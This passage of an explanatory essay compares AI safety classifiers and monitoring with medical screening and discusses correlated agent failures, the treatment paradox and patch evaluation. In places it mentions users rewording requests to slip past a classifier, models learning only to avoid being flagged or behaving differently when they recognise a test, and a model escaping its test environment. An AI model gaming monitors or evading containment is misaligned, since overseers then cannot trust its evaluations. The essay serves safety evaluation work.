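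The average also misleads anyone who tests the agent. The company has an 89% chance of having no failures in its first year. It would then have 120,000 clean results, one per copy per month, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 0.0025%, even though the true average is 40 times that.

Counting the copies as independent is a mistake. By the formula in section 3, the correlation between copies in the same month is about 0.1, so 10,000 copies provide about as much information as ten independent ones. A year of clean results is worth about 120 tests, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 2.5%. Running more copies would barely lower that limit, so the company would have to test the agent in more varied conditions, including on web pages designed to attack it.

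Correlation also reduces what a second classifier can learn. The 1,000 failures in the bad month would give it 1,000 labelled examples of the same cause. It might learn to recognise that web page perfectly and still miss the next page that causes failures. But if the company finds the cause early, it can protect every copy with a single change, which no hospital can do for its patients.

### Users, models and versions change

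Users and attackers can reword a request until the second classifier lets it through, whereas a tumour doesn't change in response to a new scanner. The classifier's flags may therefore be less accurate once attackers know about it than they were in the developer's tests before release.

Models can change in response to a classifier too. If a developer trains a model to avoid being flagged, the model may learn to behave better or only to produce text that the classifier doesn't flag. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, as section 5 discusses.

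Each new version then changes the group being rated. Queen of Hearts detected a much smaller share of blocked arteries when the mix of patients changed, even though human hearts work the same way in every hospital. A new AI model, by contrast, may fail for different reasons from the last one. Still, a classifier doesn't always stop working when the population changes. Mu and colleagues trained theirs on patients without covid-19, and it still helped to identify low-risk patients with the disease. The classifier that Uesato and colleagues trained on weak agents also found the failures of finished ones. A developer has to test whether the old classifier still works on each new version.

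### Tests that a doctor can't run

One advantage AI developers have over doctors is that they can rerun a query 1,000 times to measure its elicitation probability, while a doctor can't make a patient relive a night to see how often an artery blocks. Reruns are harder for agents that use tools.

A developer can also read a model's activations while it works. These may contain information missing from the written answer, much as an MRI scan can show a tumour that a mammogram doesn't. Activations don't provide the certainty of a biopsy, though, because researchers still have to learn from labelled examples which ones signal danger.

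The greatest advantage may be that AI developers can cause failures deliberately. Cardiologists cannot ethically block healthy arteries to collect more ECGs, but AI researchers can steer a model towards harmful answers or retrain a copy to misbehave. This gives them more failures to study, provided that the artificial failures resemble real ones. It is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained, which OpenAI's environment failed to do during the Hugging Face intrusion.

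### The treatment paradox

Acting on a correct warning can make it look wrong, because it can prevent the outcome that would have confirmed the warning. This is called the *treatment paradox*. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would die without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and save 30 of the 40. The hospital then records only ten deaths, so the flags appear to have been 10% correct instead of 40%. If researchers retrain the model on those records, it will rate such patients as fairly safe, and doctors may stop treating them.

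The Stockholm trial largely avoids this problem because a biopsy confirms the cancer before anyone treats it. Its control group, which had high scores but no MRI, will also show what happens without the second look. ECG studies are more exposed to the problem because aspirin and heparin can reopen an artery before the angiogram, as Zimmerli, Dupre and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human vs Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Coronary Occlusions in ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction*. A correct flag would then count as a false alarm. In their small test on 33 difficult ECGs, the AI flagged all 13 patients with blocked arteries and eight others, some of whom might have had a blockage that cleared before the angiogram.

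The same thing happens when a developer patches a model. Suppose a classifier flags 100 requests, and 40 of them make the model fail. The developer trains a new version on those 40, and now only 10 of the 100 requests still make it fail. Someone who judged the classifier by the new version would conclude that 90% of its flags were wrong.

Unlike a hospital, the developer can run all 100 requests through both the old and new versions, if it has kept the old one. The old version's answers show that 40 flags were correct, and the new version's answers show how much the patch helped. Similarly, when a filter blocks requests, the developer can let the model answer them in a sealed environment and never send the answers to the user.

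These reruns can make a patch look better than it is, because the new version may have learned to handle only the exact requests it was trained on. A fairer method is to train on 30 of the 40 requests and test on the other ten. If the new version passed all 30 but failed on six of the other ten, the patch would have fixed the examples but not the underlying problem. Even if it passed all ten, the developer could rule out only a failure rate above about 26% on similar requests.
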